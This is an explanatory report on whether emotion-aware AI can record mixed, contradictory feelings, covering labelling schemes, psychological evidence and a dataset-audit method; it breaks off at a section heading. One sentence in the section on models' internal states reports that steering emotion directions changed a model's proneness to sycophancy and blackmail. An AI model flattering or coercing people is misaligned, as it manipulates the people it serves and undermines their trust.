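# Can emotion-aware AI represent mixed and contradictory feelings?

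## What emotion-aware AI records, and what counts as a mixed feeling

Emotion-aware AI is software that assigns feelings to people based on what they write, how they speak or how their faces move. Researchers call the task emotion recognition, or sentiment analysis when the only options are positive, negative and neutral. Most systems assign a single feeling to each message or stretch of speech, but people often report feeling good and bad at the same time, for instance at a graduation or when a child leaves home. Whether software can record this depends partly on its design and partly on what counts as a mixed feeling, since people use the phrase for several different things in everyday speech.

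### From message to label

An emotion-aware system passes an input, such as a text message or a recorded call, to a model. The model scores each emotion on a fixed list, and the system returns the highest-scoring emotion as a label. A person or another program then acts on that label.

The practice of keeping one answer starts earlier, in the training data. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that the prevailing practice for speech is to ask several people to label each example and keep the most common answer. Research on conversation mostly works the same way. In several of the datasets listed in the survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025), annotators gave each utterance one emotion out of six or seven. A single-label scheme like this allows exactly one emotion per item, while a multi-label scheme allows any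 number.

The labels have consequences outside research. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Union representatives said in interviews that the resulting scores can move the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent. Managers and software suppliers usually assure staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a call, and many of the representatives doubted it. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. Other uses include content moderation, lie detection and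 therapeutic chatbots, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*

European law defines the field more narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act counts a program as an emotion recognition system only if it works from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The Act forbids employers and educational institutions to infer emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of call centres that track their employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text.

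### Categories and dimensions

Developers describe feelings in one of two vocabularies. The older one in software uses categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, adding trust and anticipation, and arranged them on a wheel with joy opposite sadness. He also described 24 dyads, pairs of emotions that combine into another emotion. They include every pair except the four pairs of opposites, so joy with sadness is missing. Some recent datasets use 27 emotions plus "neutral".

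The other vocabulary uses dimensions. In James Russell's circumplex model, every feeling is a point on two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). Excitement is high on both axes, and gloom is low on both. A point can have only one valence, so a system that gives each message one point cannot represent a message that is both pleasant and unpleasant. The rival Evaluative Space Model gives positive and negative feeling separate axes, so a person can be high on both.

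Developers often translate emotion categories into valence with a fixed table (joy is positive, sadness negative), a step called polarity projection. How well this works depends on the emotion. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) measured how well each emotion label sorts tweets by valence, using English, Arabic and Spanish tweets that annotators had separately labelled for emotion and scored for valence. The measure runs from 0 (the label gives no information) to 1 (it separates the tweets perfectly). Joy scored 0.88, sadness 0.68, fear 0.45 and surprise 0.08. Assigning surprise either sign is therefore close to guessing, even when a message expresses only one feeling.

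### One message through the pipeline

Suppose someone sends a chatbot this message: "I got the job in Leeds. I'm thrilled, and I've cried all week about leaving Mum."

A single-label system using Ekman's list might score the text 0.52 for happiness and 0.41 for sadness, with the rest spread across the other four emotions. (The figures are invented, but the procedure is typical.) The system returns "happiness", which isn't false, but the chatbot then congratulates the writer and doesn't mention Mum. If the writer had described the crying a little more strongly, the label might have flipped to "sadness", and the chatbot would have offered only comfort.

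A positive/negative classifier has to choose as well, and here it would probably return "positive". A model that scores valence from −1 to +1 may instead average the two halves. A thrill at +0.8 and a week of crying at −0.7 average about +0.05, roughly the score for a neutral sentence such as "My train leaves at nine."

Amazon Comprehend, a commercial text-analysis service, can also label text "mixed", which AWS's *Sentiment* page defines as expressing both positive and negative sentiments. That label would be right for the Leeds message, but it doesn't show which feelings are present, how strong each one is or what they are about.

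### What counts as a mixed feeling

Psychologists haven't settled on a name for mixed feelings. Moore and Martin (2022), in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, found ten terms in use, including "poignancy", "emotional complexity" and "affective synchrony", and some of them also cover other things. They report that most researchers mean positive and negative feelings present in one person at the same time, and this report uses that definition. Some theorists deny that this strictly happens, because they see pleasant and unpleasant as two ends of one scale. Five other things look much the same as mixed feelings in a dataset.

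A blend is any two or more emotions felt together. Every mixed feeling is therefore a blend, but a blend of emotions with the same valence is not a mixed feeling. "I'm thrilled, and so proud of myself" combines excitement and pride, the example in *The Dominance of Blended Emotions*, and both are positive. *Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) notes that hardly anyone disputes that such pairs occur. The distinction matters to builders because a positive/negative classifier handles "thrilled and proud" correctly, while a count of multi-label items will include it even though it isn't mixed. *Mixed Emotions* (2017), a study of randomly sampled moments of inner experience, instead uses "blended" for separate emotions that a person experiences as a single feeling. An output of "joy, sadness" could describe either one bittersweet feeling or two distinct feelings side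 by side.

Ambivalence means holding both positive and negative evaluations of the same object or choice. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, give the example of a pecan pie that is attractive for its taste and unattractive for its calories. "The Leeds job pays well but the hours are awful, and I can't decide" expresses ambivalence, though its writer may be quite calm. The writer of the original message shows no doubt about the job. Schneider and Schwarz class ambivalence as one form of mixed feeling, and the two often occur together. But a firm that wants to know whether a customer will cancel needs the customer's evaluations, while a counselling service needs to know how the person feels.

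Their review also explains why ambivalence is easily mistaken for indifference. On a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", people with strong views both ways tend to mark the midpoint, and so do people with no view. Asking for a positive rating P and a negative rating N separately distinguishes the two groups. One formula then scores ambivalence as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, which is highest when both ratings are strong and evenly matched. On scales that start at zero, ratings of 5 and 4 give 3.5, ratings of 0 and 0 give 0, and ratings of 5 and 0 give −2.5.

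Feelings can also follow one another. Someone who writes "I was thrilled when the letter came, and by evening I was in tears" is reporting two feelings some hours apart. A system that labels the whole message "joy, sadness" describes the text correctly but has not found a mixed feeling. The same problem occurs in video over shorter periods. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video models, describes sitcom clips in which a surprised reaction, a brief rebuke and a laugh track all fall within a few seconds. Theorists disagree about how fast feelings must alternate to count as simultaneous. Berrios and colleagues accept alternation quick enough to keep both feelings active, while others hold that a person consciously has only one feeling at a time. The Leeds message also leaves some doubt about whether the feelings overlap. It puts the thrill in the present and the crying over the past week, so a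 reader has to infer that the sadness is still there.

A whole-text classifier may well label a text mixed when it praises one thing and condemns another, as in "The new job is great. The trains to Leeds are a disgrace." Amazon Comprehend can also attach a sentiment to each entity mentioned in a text, as AWS's *Amazon Comprehend Documentation* describes, which separates the praise from the complaint. Still, a mixed feeling can have more than one object. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argued that a person who is happy about event A and sad about event B simply has two emotions about two events. Berrios and colleagues reply that the two feelings converge on the person who has them. The definition above adopts their view, so the Leeds writer's feelings about the job and about Mum are mixed. The text about the trains differs because it gives no sign that the writer is feeling both things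 now.

Uncertainty in the reader is the easiest of the five to mistake for a mixed feeling. "Well, that's me off to Leeds, then" could be cheerful or miserable. If half the annotators choose joy and half choose sadness, the tally looks like a mixed feeling, although each annotator thought the writer had a single emotion. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people re-labelled a sample of conversation turns, each choosing one emotion per turn, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote. They concluded that the disagreement wasn't random and that one utterance could support several plausible readings. Model scores are ambiguous in the same way, because 0.52 for happiness and 0.41 for sadness can mean that both are present or that the model is uncertain which one is.

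### What people feel, express and infer

The Leeds writer put both feelings into words, but many people don't. Someone in the same position might feel both and post only "Got the job in Leeds!!", and no analysis of that text can detect the crying. What a person feels, what they express and what a reader infers are different things, and most datasets record the reader's inference.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, compared the emotions that writers reported with those that readers inferred. They collected 7,200 social media posts with images from 1,101 writers, who labelled both the emotion an event had caused in them and the emotion they had expressed in the post. Three readers then tried to reconstruct the writer's answers for each of 1,440 posts. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the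 share of assigned labels that were right) with recall (the share of right labels that the reader found). Averaged over six emotions, individual readers scored 0.47 against the writers and 0.57 against one another. Majority voting raised the first score only to 0.48. Readers evidently share some habits of interpretation that the writers don't, so agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they have identified the writer's feeling correctly.

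Li and colleagues found a similar gap with a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. They gathered 729 posts that 123 people had written and labelled themselves. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race averaged an F1 of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of those traits averaged 0.28. Five language models, now superseded, averaged 0.40. The longer list makes the task harder, which probably explains part of the difference from Bagdon and colleagues' figures. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports that participants in customer-service chats also sometimes recorded annoyance where outside annotators chose "neutral".

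A model trained on readers' labels learns to predict what readers would infer. That may be enough for a moderation tool, but it is a limitation for a therapeutic chatbot. The limitation is especially serious for mixed feelings, because a reader who misses one of the two feelings will record an ordinary single emotion.

### Three senses of "represent"

Whether emotion-aware AI can represent the Leeds writer's feelings is really three questions.

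An emotion-aware system's specification shows whether its output format can record two contradictory feelings at once. A single label from Ekman's list can record only one feeling. The label "mixed" records that positive and negative feelings are both present but doesn't name them, while a multi-label output can contain happiness and sadness together.

A multi-label classifier can return both happiness and sadness for the Leeds message, but it may still return happiness alone. Only a test on suitable examples can show whether a model predicts both emotions when its output format allows them.

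The model's internal states may also represent both feelings, whatever the system prints. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and researchers look for directions in that numerical space that correspond to particular concepts. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found a low-dimensional emotional space that held up across eight datasets in five languages. They could also shift a model's internal representation of a text's emotion while preserving the text's meaning. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which looks for emotion vectors in open models, reports that another team extracted 171 of them, one direction per emotion concept, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding or removing such directions changed the model's behavior,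 including how prone it was to sycophancy and blackmail.

Earlier work had found a single direction running from negative to positive sentiment, and along that line a thrill and a week of crying would tend to cancel out. Separate directions for joy and sadness allow both to be strong at once. Showing that both are strong when the model processes the Leeds message would still require measuring them on that message and others like it. A strong sadness direction would mean only that the model has encoded sadness as part of what the text is about, not that the model is sad.

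## Evidence that people feel good and bad at once

Psychologists have argued about mixed feelings since the early days of their science. In an early experiment described in a review by Berrios and colleagues, Kellogg showed people pleasant and unpleasant pictures in quick alternation, such as a cat and then a surgical operation. He concluded that people could have two opposite feelings at once unless one was much stronger. Young replied that people who reported mixed feelings were making a "meaning error", mistaking their knowledge that one thing was pleasant and the other unpleasant for feeling both. If Young was right, one valence score could describe anybody at any given moment, and the Leeds message would be hard to label only because of how people talk about their feelings.

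### Two models of pleasant and unpleasant feeling

Russell's circumplex model, which has a single valence axis, originally predicted an almost perfect negative correlation between happiness and sadness, with sadness falling gradually as happiness rose. In 1999 Russell and Carroll replaced this with a stricter rule, under which people who feel any happiness feel no sadness. The rule is easy to test because anyone who feels even slightly happy and slightly sad at the same moment violates it.

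John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's evaluative space model (1994) proposes that one process responds to what might benefit a person and another to what might harm them. One can rise as the other falls, one can change alone, or both can rise together, which the model calls co-activation. The model implies that co-activation should be rare because an animal that is both drawn towards something and driven away from it has no clear guidance about what to do, which should make the state unpleasant, unstable and often short. Both models therefore predict that on an ordinary day most people feel happy or sad but not both, and they disagree only about unusual occasions.

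Some of the evidence for separate positive and negative processes comes from taste. Animals given a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine rapidly alternate between facial movements of liking and disgust. Russell accepted that reactions to a thing can be positive and negative together, but he maintained that happiness and sadness, as conscious states, exclude each other. The dispute is therefore about whether both processes can reach a person's awareness at once.

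### Happy and sad on the same questionnaire

Questionnaires can make people appear to have mixed feelings when they don't. Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale running from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to name the unlabelled points. Everyone gave the lowest of those points a negative name such as "sad", and most put "neutral" near the middle. Someone who feels nothing in particular might therefore mark the middle of both a "happy" scale and a "sad" scale, and appear to feel both. To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked whether the person felt happy, yes or no, and asked how happy only if the answer was yes. With that format, 11 per cent of their participants reported being both happy and sad.

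In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) used their opponents' format on occasions that seemed likely to stir both feelings. They first asked 177 people going into or coming out of *Life Is Beautiful* at an Ohio cinema how they felt "right now". In the film, a father uses comedy to hide the reality of a concentration camp from his son. Of those going in, 10 per cent reported being both happy and sad, compared with 44 per cent of those coming out. Among 192 first-year university students, 16 per cent reported both feelings on a typical November day and 54 per cent on the day they handed back their dormitory keys. Among 115 University of Chicago students, 20 per cent did so on a typical July day and 50 per cent just after graduation.

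The questionnaires also asked about other pairs of opposites, such as calm and tense or excited and depressed, in case people say yes to more questions when they are stirred up. That habit would have raised those pairs too, but only the happy and sad pair rose. The share of students who said they were both relaxed and stressed fell on moving day, from 38 to 20 per cent.

The questions themselves may have created the mixed feelings. A graduate who is asked about sadness may look for something sad and then feel it. Larsen and colleagues replied that everyone's life contains pleasures and pains, so the questions should have produced mixed feelings on typical days too, and they mostly didn't. This is only a partial answer, because a graduation gives people more sad things to find. The order of the questions sometimes mattered. After the film, 54 per cent reported both feelings when the sadness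 question came first and 35 per cent when it came second. Graduates showed the opposite pattern, and on moving day the order made no difference. In either order, more people reported both feelings after the film than before it.

The three studies leave much unresolved. The researchers compared different people on different occasions, did not assign them at random, and counted someone who was "slightly" sad the same as someone who was extremely sad. Around half of the participants reported no mixed feelings, even on days the researchers had chosen as likely to produce them. Larsen and Hershfield (2021) say that the 2001 team had no hypotheses about when people would have mixed feelings and simply looked for situations where they suspected them.

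The students also rated how "bittersweet" they felt. The graduates scored higher than students on a typical day, but the students who were moving out did not, even though more than half of them had reported both feelings. A follow-up found that 24 per cent of first-year students at the Ohio university defined the word wrongly, compared with 7 per cent of final-year students in Chicago. If a list of labels includes "bittersweet", some people will probably avoid it because they don't know what it means.

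### Putting a number on the mixture

Suppose a person rates positive feeling P at 4 and negative feeling N at 3, each on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5. Subtracting N from P gives +1, a mildly pleasant score that hides how strongly the person reported feeling both. Psychologists use two other formulas.

The minimum index, MIN(P, N), is the smaller of the two ratings, here 3. The reasoning is that feelings can be mixed only to the extent that the weaker one is present. If either feeling is absent, the index is 0.

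Griffin's index is the ambivalence formula from the previous section, (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. For ratings of 4 and 3, the average is 3.5 and the difference is 1, so the index is 2.5. The formula equals one and a half times the weaker rating minus half the stronger one, so the index falls as the stronger feeling grows and reaches zero when one feeling is three times as strong as the other.

| Positive (P) | Negative (N) | P − N | MIN | Griffin |
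|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | +1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a weakness of MIN, which stays at 3 when the positive feeling rises from 4 to 5. The third row shows a weakness of Griffin's index, which gives a person with some of each feeling the same score as a person with neither. MIN is the safer choice for detecting mixed feelings. Griffin's index is better suited to measuring ambivalence, such as how torn a customer is between staying and leaving, where the balance between the two feelings matters more.

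Both formulas need a scale that starts at zero. *Direct versus indirect measures of mixed emotions in predictive models* (2023) computed MIN from seven-point scales on which 1 meant not feeling the emotion at all. On these scales, a person who felt nothing and a person who was purely happy would both get a MIN of 1. Subtracting 1 from each rating first fixes this. Participants rated their feelings over the past 15 minutes, so a high MIN could come from ten happy minutes followed by five sad ones, and neither index shows whether the feelings overlapped.

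Researchers also ask people directly whether their feelings are mixed, or count how many people report both feelings, as the 2001 studies did. A fourth method gives participants two buttons, one to hold down while they feel good and the other while they feel bad. They can hold both or neither, and the researcher measures how long they hold both.

### Sixty-three experiments together

Berrios and colleagues pooled experiments that had tried to produce mixed feelings with films, music, pictures, advertisements, memories or imagined situations. Their search turned up 826 articles and theses, 35 of which contained 63 usable studies with 7,157 participants. On average, people reported 0.77 standard deviations more mixed feeling after the procedure than before it, or than a control group reported (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 0.87). A much larger review of experiments that induced emotions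 of any kind found an average increase of 0.51 standard deviations.

The effect also appeared with emotion pairs other than happiness and sadness. The average effect was 0.77 for happiness with sadness (29 studies), 1.07 for disgust with amusement (five studies), and 0.53 for hope with fear (three studies). Fear with happiness had the largest average, 1.28, but this comes from two studies in a single paper, with effects of 0.58 and 2.12. The differences between pairs were not statistically significant.

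Berrios and colleagues also tested whether effect size depended on the method. The table gives the change in effect size for studies that used each method, compared with studies that did not.

| Method | Change in effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *How researchers measured the mixture* | | |
| MIN or a similar formula | −0.20 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Two buttons held in real time | +0.10 | −0.23 to 0.43 |
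| Counts of people or occasions with both feelings | +0.04 | −0.23 to 0.31 |
| Direct question about mixed feelings | +0.57 | −0.03 to 1.12 |
| *How researchers produced it* | | |
| Advertisements | −0.25 | −0.55 to 0.06 |
| Pictures | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Music | +0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |
| Personal experiences | +0.04 | −0.33 to 0.40 |
| Films | +0.07 | −0.21 to 0.35 |
| Simulated or imagined situations | +0.18 | −0.07 to 0.43 |

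Only the interval for MIN excludes zero, so the way researchers produced the feelings made no detectable difference. Direct questions gave larger effects, as we would expect if participants were giving the answer they thought was wanted. But only three studies used direct questions, and one had 652 of their 740 participants. The strictest measure still produced clear effects. Samples with more women showed larger effects, but Berrios and colleagues could not tell whether women feel more mixed emotion, notice it more or report it more readily.

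Journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates averages of this kind. When Berrios and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell from 0.77 to 0.53, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.63. The corrected figure is the better one to quote, and it is still far from zero. It measures how much the experiments raised people's reports of mixed feelings, but doesn't give the share of people who had them. The results are also compatible with the view that participants were reporting something other than two simultaneous feelings.

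### How often it happens in daily life

The experiments focused on unusual moments. To study ordinary days, researchers prompt people at intervals to report how they feel right then. In one such study, more than 11,000 people used a smartphone app. According to Scientific American, participants felt only positive emotions 41 per cent of the time, only negative ones 16 per cent of the time, and a mixture 33 per cent of the time. Mixtures thus made up more than a third of the moments in which people felt any emotion.

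Other studies give much lower figures, and most of the difference seems to come from how they define mixed feelings. Researchers who count any positive feeling alongside any negative one, however faint, find mixtures in 30 to 50 per cent of reports. Those who count only specific pairs, such as happiness with sadness, or only feelings of at least moderate strength, find them in about 5 to 15 per cent. People are often content and a little worried but rarely very happy and very sad at once.

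By contrast, *Mixed Emotions*, the study of randomly sampled inner experience, reports that people usually have no feelings at a given moment, most often have just one when they have any, and only occasionally have several distinct feelings at once. App users choosing from a list of emotions apparently tick some that they would not otherwise have noticed. Anyone building a test set from ordinary messages therefore has to decide how faint a feeling can be and still count, because the expected share of mixed items could be one in twenty or one in two depending on that choice.

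### Whether the two feelings overlap

People may be switching quickly between two feelings and reporting both. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared this to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A viewer sees one orientation at a time but may well say they saw both.

Larsen and McGraw tested this in a series of studies published in 2011, using clips from *Life Is Beautiful* and the two buttons. In one study, they compared the bittersweet clip with a clip that was mostly happy in its first part and sad in its second. They counted only the time when participants held both buttons for more than a second, which should remove most of the overlap caused by slow finger movements. Participants held both buttons for longer during the bittersweet clip.

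Mixed feelings were still rare. In two of the studies, most participants never reported them for even a second of a clip lasting almost 20 minutes, and in three others, 84 per cent reported none afterwards. Larsen and McGraw remarked that at first sight their data looked like the best evidence yet that people cannot feel happy and sad at once. They relied on the finding that participants reported significantly more mixed feelings after the bittersweet material than after the control material.

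Russell objected that the comparison was unfair. The control clip gave viewers perhaps one chance to switch, from happy to sad, while the bittersweet clip gave them many, and viewers could hold both buttons for a while at each switch. A fairer control would alternate as often as the bittersweet clip but keep its happy and sad moments apart. Carrera and Oceja found that people reported more simultaneous feelings when describing longer periods, and that the overlap may disappear if the period is short enough. The evaluative space model can account for some of this, since it allows fast alternation to keep both processes active, but that makes the two theories harder to tell apart.

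Bodily measures don't rely on people reporting their feelings, but they still may not show whether good and bad feelings occur at the same moment. *Lay conceptions of "being moved" ("bewegt sein")* (Schindler, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of people who were deeply moved by poems and film clips. The muscle that draws the brows together, a sign of negative feeling, was active in these people, as were the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth and the brain's reward circuitry. Another team did not find this brow activity, but it used only joyful clips. In Schindler and colleagues' own study, 106 people described a moving experience and what "being moved" meant to them, and the experiences fell into a joyful type and a sad type. Schindler and colleagues propose that the emotion is pleasant overall but typically includes negative components in varying amounts.

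In a 2024 study that tested the question more directly, Anthony Vaccaro, Jonas Kaplan and colleagues at the University of Southern California scanned the brains of 27 people watching *One Small Step*, an animated film about a girl whose father dies. The participants then watched it again and marked when they had felt positive, negative or mixed emotions. One of the researchers writes in a USC Dornsife account that the insular cortex, which links deeper brain regions with the cortex, had consistent patterns for positive and for negative feelings but none for mixed ones. The amygdala had no consistent pattern for mixed feelings either. In other brain regions, the team did find activity that accompanied mixed feelings. ScienceBlog's *Are mixed emotions real* quotes Vaccaro as saying that this activity "held steady over time", which he took as evidence against people switching back and forth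 between two states.

This is suggestive, but it can't rule out rapid alternation between good and bad feelings. Functional imaging tracks blood flow, which responds over several seconds, so quick switching would look steady. The participants also marked their feelings from memory on a second viewing. The British Psychological Society noted that nobody had yet replicated the work. In Vaccaro's own theoretical framework, as the Society for Affective Science's *Issue 6* describes it, brainstem nuclei coordinate quick alternations, while different levels of the brain handle positive and negative affect at the same time.

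### Russell's explanation of the reports

Russell defends the circumplex mainly by arguing that "emotion" covers several things, only one of which has to be bipolar. He calls this core affect, the basic state of feeling good or bad and energised or drained, and a person has only one core affect at a time. People also judge the things around them, and they can make many judgments at once, for example that a cookie tastes good and is bad for their health. They name their own state by noticing that it resembles "fear" or "excitement", and how they feel on a roller coaster can resemble both.

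On this view, each person leaving the cinema had one core affect. They said they were happy and sad because they were also describing the film's lovely and terrible parts, or because their state resembled what both words describe. Hoemann and Barrett (2017) give a related explanation, that shifts of attention produce several distinct but linked emotional events, which a person perceives as one mixed episode.

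In reply, Larsen and McGraw pointed to a study by Andrade and Cohen in which horror fans reported happiness and fear together while they watched frightening clips. The clips contained nothing happy, so the fans can't have been describing the content. Russell answered that the scale included the word "glad", which a fan might tick because they were glad to be watching that sort of film.

The 2001 cinema study also asked viewers whether they felt pleased and displeased, and Larsen and colleagues suspected that people used those words to rate the film. About 8 per cent reported being both pleased and displeased afterwards, compared with 44 per cent who reported being both happy and sad. If Larsen and colleagues were right, few viewers had a mixed opinion of the film, which fits poorly with the idea that people were also rating it when they said they felt happy and sad. This doesn't refute Russell,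 because a viewer can be wholly pleased with a film and still find the events in it both lovely and terrible.

Larsen later accepted in "Holes in the Case for Mixed Emotions" (2017; abstract on PhilArchive) that gaps remain in the case. He suggested that it may never be settled, partly because the competing hypotheses may not be entirely falsifiable. There is strong evidence that people sincerely report both feelings for the same short period, and that they do so more on some occasions than on others. The evidence that the two feelings are truly simultaneous is weaker.

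### What a system has to record

If positive and negative feelings can be strong at the same time, a system needs to record the strength of each separately. In the worked example, it has to keep both the 4 and the 3, because the MIN of 3 would not show which feeling was stronger. It also has to keep the names of the emotions, because disgust with amusement and happiness with sadness could both produce a 4 and a 3, and the system should respond to them differently.

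Feeling happy and sad at once may itself be informative. Adler and Hershfield (2012), in *Mixed Emotional Experience Is Associated with and Precedes Improvements in Psychological Well-Being*, followed 47 adults in psychotherapy who wrote about their lives and treatment before the first session and between later ones. Trained raters marked eight emotions as present or absent in each of 518 texts. One man wrote about the good news of his wife's pregnancy, after an earlier loss, and about his sadness at still having no job. Happiness together with sadness was associated with improvements in well-being that neither emotion explained separately, and changes in the mixture came before the improvements. The sample is small, and the design can't show that the mixture caused the improvements. But a program that recorded only the strongest emotion in each text would have lost the mixture that the study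 examined.

If people only alternate between good and bad feelings, one valence value per moment is enough, provided that the system records when each value applied and measures faster than people switch. If someone spends five seconds at +4 and five at −3, a video system that averages over those ten seconds returns +0.5, which describes neither half. On Russell's account, the system would need one value for how the person feels and a separate evaluation of each thing they are reacting to.

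Written messages seldom show whether two feelings occurred at the same moment or alternated quickly. The man in therapy was describing a couple of weeks, so a reader cannot tell whether his happiness and sadness overlapped. Whichever theory is correct, a text system therefore has to record both feelings for the message as a whole and leave open whether they overlapped unless the writer says. Alternation creates an extra risk in conversation, because a program that keeps only the latest state loses the earlier one when the person switches. This is most dangerous when the two states are a wish to live and a wish to die.

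## Auditing a dataset for what one label discards

Most teams train on an existing dataset after converting its labels to suit their product. If some items carried opposed labels (at least one conventionally positive and one conventionally negative emotion), the conversion can remove them without anyone noticing. A few counts are enough to find out how many there were and what happened to them.

Öhman and Mohammad made these counts in October 2026 for tweets from a 2018 competition and for Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset built at Google. Their analysis took about ten hours on ordinary processors. Anyone can repeat it by keeping each annotator's raw answers, sorting the emotions by valence, counting the opposed sets, comparing the count with chance, and checking how converting and filtering the labels affects the opposed sets.

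### Start from the raw judgments

A judgment is one annotator's complete answer for one item. Most published datasets contain only a reference label that combines several people's judgments, so nobody can tell from it whether one person saw two feelings or two people disagreed.

For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues gave each of 58,009 English comments to three raters, and to two more if the first three did not agree on any emotion. Raters could tick any of 27 emotions or "neutral", but were told to tick only emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. The team released every rater's answers.

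The tweets come from *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018), a contest with tasks in English, Arabic and Spanish. The standard labels combine the answers of about seven people per tweet, and an emotion counts if more than a quarter of them chose it. The tweets also have a separate valence score, which GoEmotions lacks. Annotators saw four tweets at a time and picked the writers who seemed to feel most positive and most negative, and the organisers turned these choices into a score from 0 to 1. An auditor can therefore check the polarity implied by the emotion labels against people's direct judgments of the same tweet.

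The English tweets also let us directly measure what one label discards, because annotators first chose the single emotion that best described the writer's state and then ticked any others that applied (Mohammad and Kiritchenko, *Understanding Emotions*).

| Emotion | Best single label (% of tweets) | Applies at all (% of tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| Anger | 23.8 | 36.1 |
| Sadness | 12.8 | 29.4 |
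| Optimism | 4.8 | 31.3 |
| Disgust | 3.5 | 36.6 |
| Love | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| Pessimism | 0.6 | 11.6 |

Disgust applies to more than a third of the tweets but is the best label for about one in thirty. Part of the gap comes from the counting rules, since an emotion needed the most votes to be the best label but only a quarter of the votes to apply. Under a stricter rule of 40 per cent, disgust still applies to 25.4 per cent of tweets and optimism to 18.0 per cent. Most of the loss from keeping only the best label doesn't affect valence, because disgust usually accompanies anger, and optimism usually accompanies joy. A single label can therefore discard a lot of detail even in a dataset where few texts combine positive and negative emotions, so an auditor has to count those texts separately.

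### Sort the emotions by valence

GoEmotions groups its emotions into 12 positive, 11 negative and four ambiguous ones (surprise, realization, curiosity and confusion). An auditor who uses the dataset's own grouping can't be accused of choosing one to suit the result.

Where separate valence scores exist, an auditor can also measure how much each label reveals about valence. Öhman and Mohammad's measure, diagnosticity or D, is the one on which joy and surprise scored so differently in the first section. To calculate it for an emotion, take one random tweet that carries the label and one that doesn't. AUC is the probability that the tweet with the label has the higher valence score, and

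D = |2 × (AUC − 0.5)|

Joy has a D of 0.879, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94, so a joyful tweet ranks above a tweet without joy about 94 times in 100. Sadness has a D of 0.679 but an AUC of about 0.16, because sad tweets usually rank below tweets without sadness. Surprise has a D of 0.076, so its AUC is only about 0.04 away from 0.5, the value for a useless label.

An emotion can have a typical valence and still get a middling D. Fearful tweets average about 0.36 on the valence scale, close to the 0.32 of sad ones, but fear's D is only 0.445 because its comparison group includes sad and angry tweets, which also score low. Surprise does sit in the middle of the valence scale. In a separate set of 1,192 news headlines, those that expressed surprise averaged 3.015 on a scale from 1 to 5.

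Öhman and Mohammad suggest treating joy, love, sadness, anger and disgust as strong evidence of valence, and optimism, pessimism, fear and trust as weaker evidence. They would count anticipation and surprise as neither positive nor negative. The cut-offs between these groups are descriptive, and nobody has tested them as rules.

Even when an emotion label is reliable, the valence of the tweets that carry it depends on their other labels. Tweets labeled with anger score 0.20 higher on the 0-to-1 valence scale when they are also labeled with joy, and tweets labeled with joy score 0.20 lower when they are also labeled with anger. In the paper's other experiment, readers often changed their valence judgment of a single word once they saw it in a sentence.

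### Count the opposed sets

Of the 2,076 test tweets with at least one emotion label, 246 (11.8 per cent) have opposed labels. This share isn't an estimate of how common mixed feelings are on Twitter, because the organisers found most of their tweets by searching for emotional words and emoji. It also can't show that any one annotator saw both feelings in the same tweet.

GoEmotions has the raw judgments needed to settle that second point. Öhman and Mohammad dropped the answers that raters had marked as very unclear, which left 207,814 judgments. In about 5,860 of these, a single rater ticked both a positive and a negative emotion. The percentage depends on what that number is divided by.

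| Counted among | Total | Opposed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments with two or more emotions | 35,994 | 16.28% | 39.53% |
| Judgments with at least one emotion | about 153,000 | 3.84% | 9.31% |
| Comments with an emotion label after filtering | 38,242 | 2.68% | not calculated |

The top two rows describe the same 5,860 judgments. Raters ticked only one emotion in about three-quarters of their emotional judgments. Those judgments can't contain opposing emotions, so including them lowers the percentage. The bottom row counts comments instead of judgments, after a filter removes any emotion that only one rater chose.

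The 16.28 per cent figure shows that annotators clearly don't treat positive and negative emotions as mutually exclusive. For a builder estimating how much of the emotional material a single polarity would misdescribe, the relevant figure is 3.84 per cent. Anyone training on the standard filtered labels will find opposed sets in only 2.68 per cent of the comments that still have an emotion.

### Compare the count with chance

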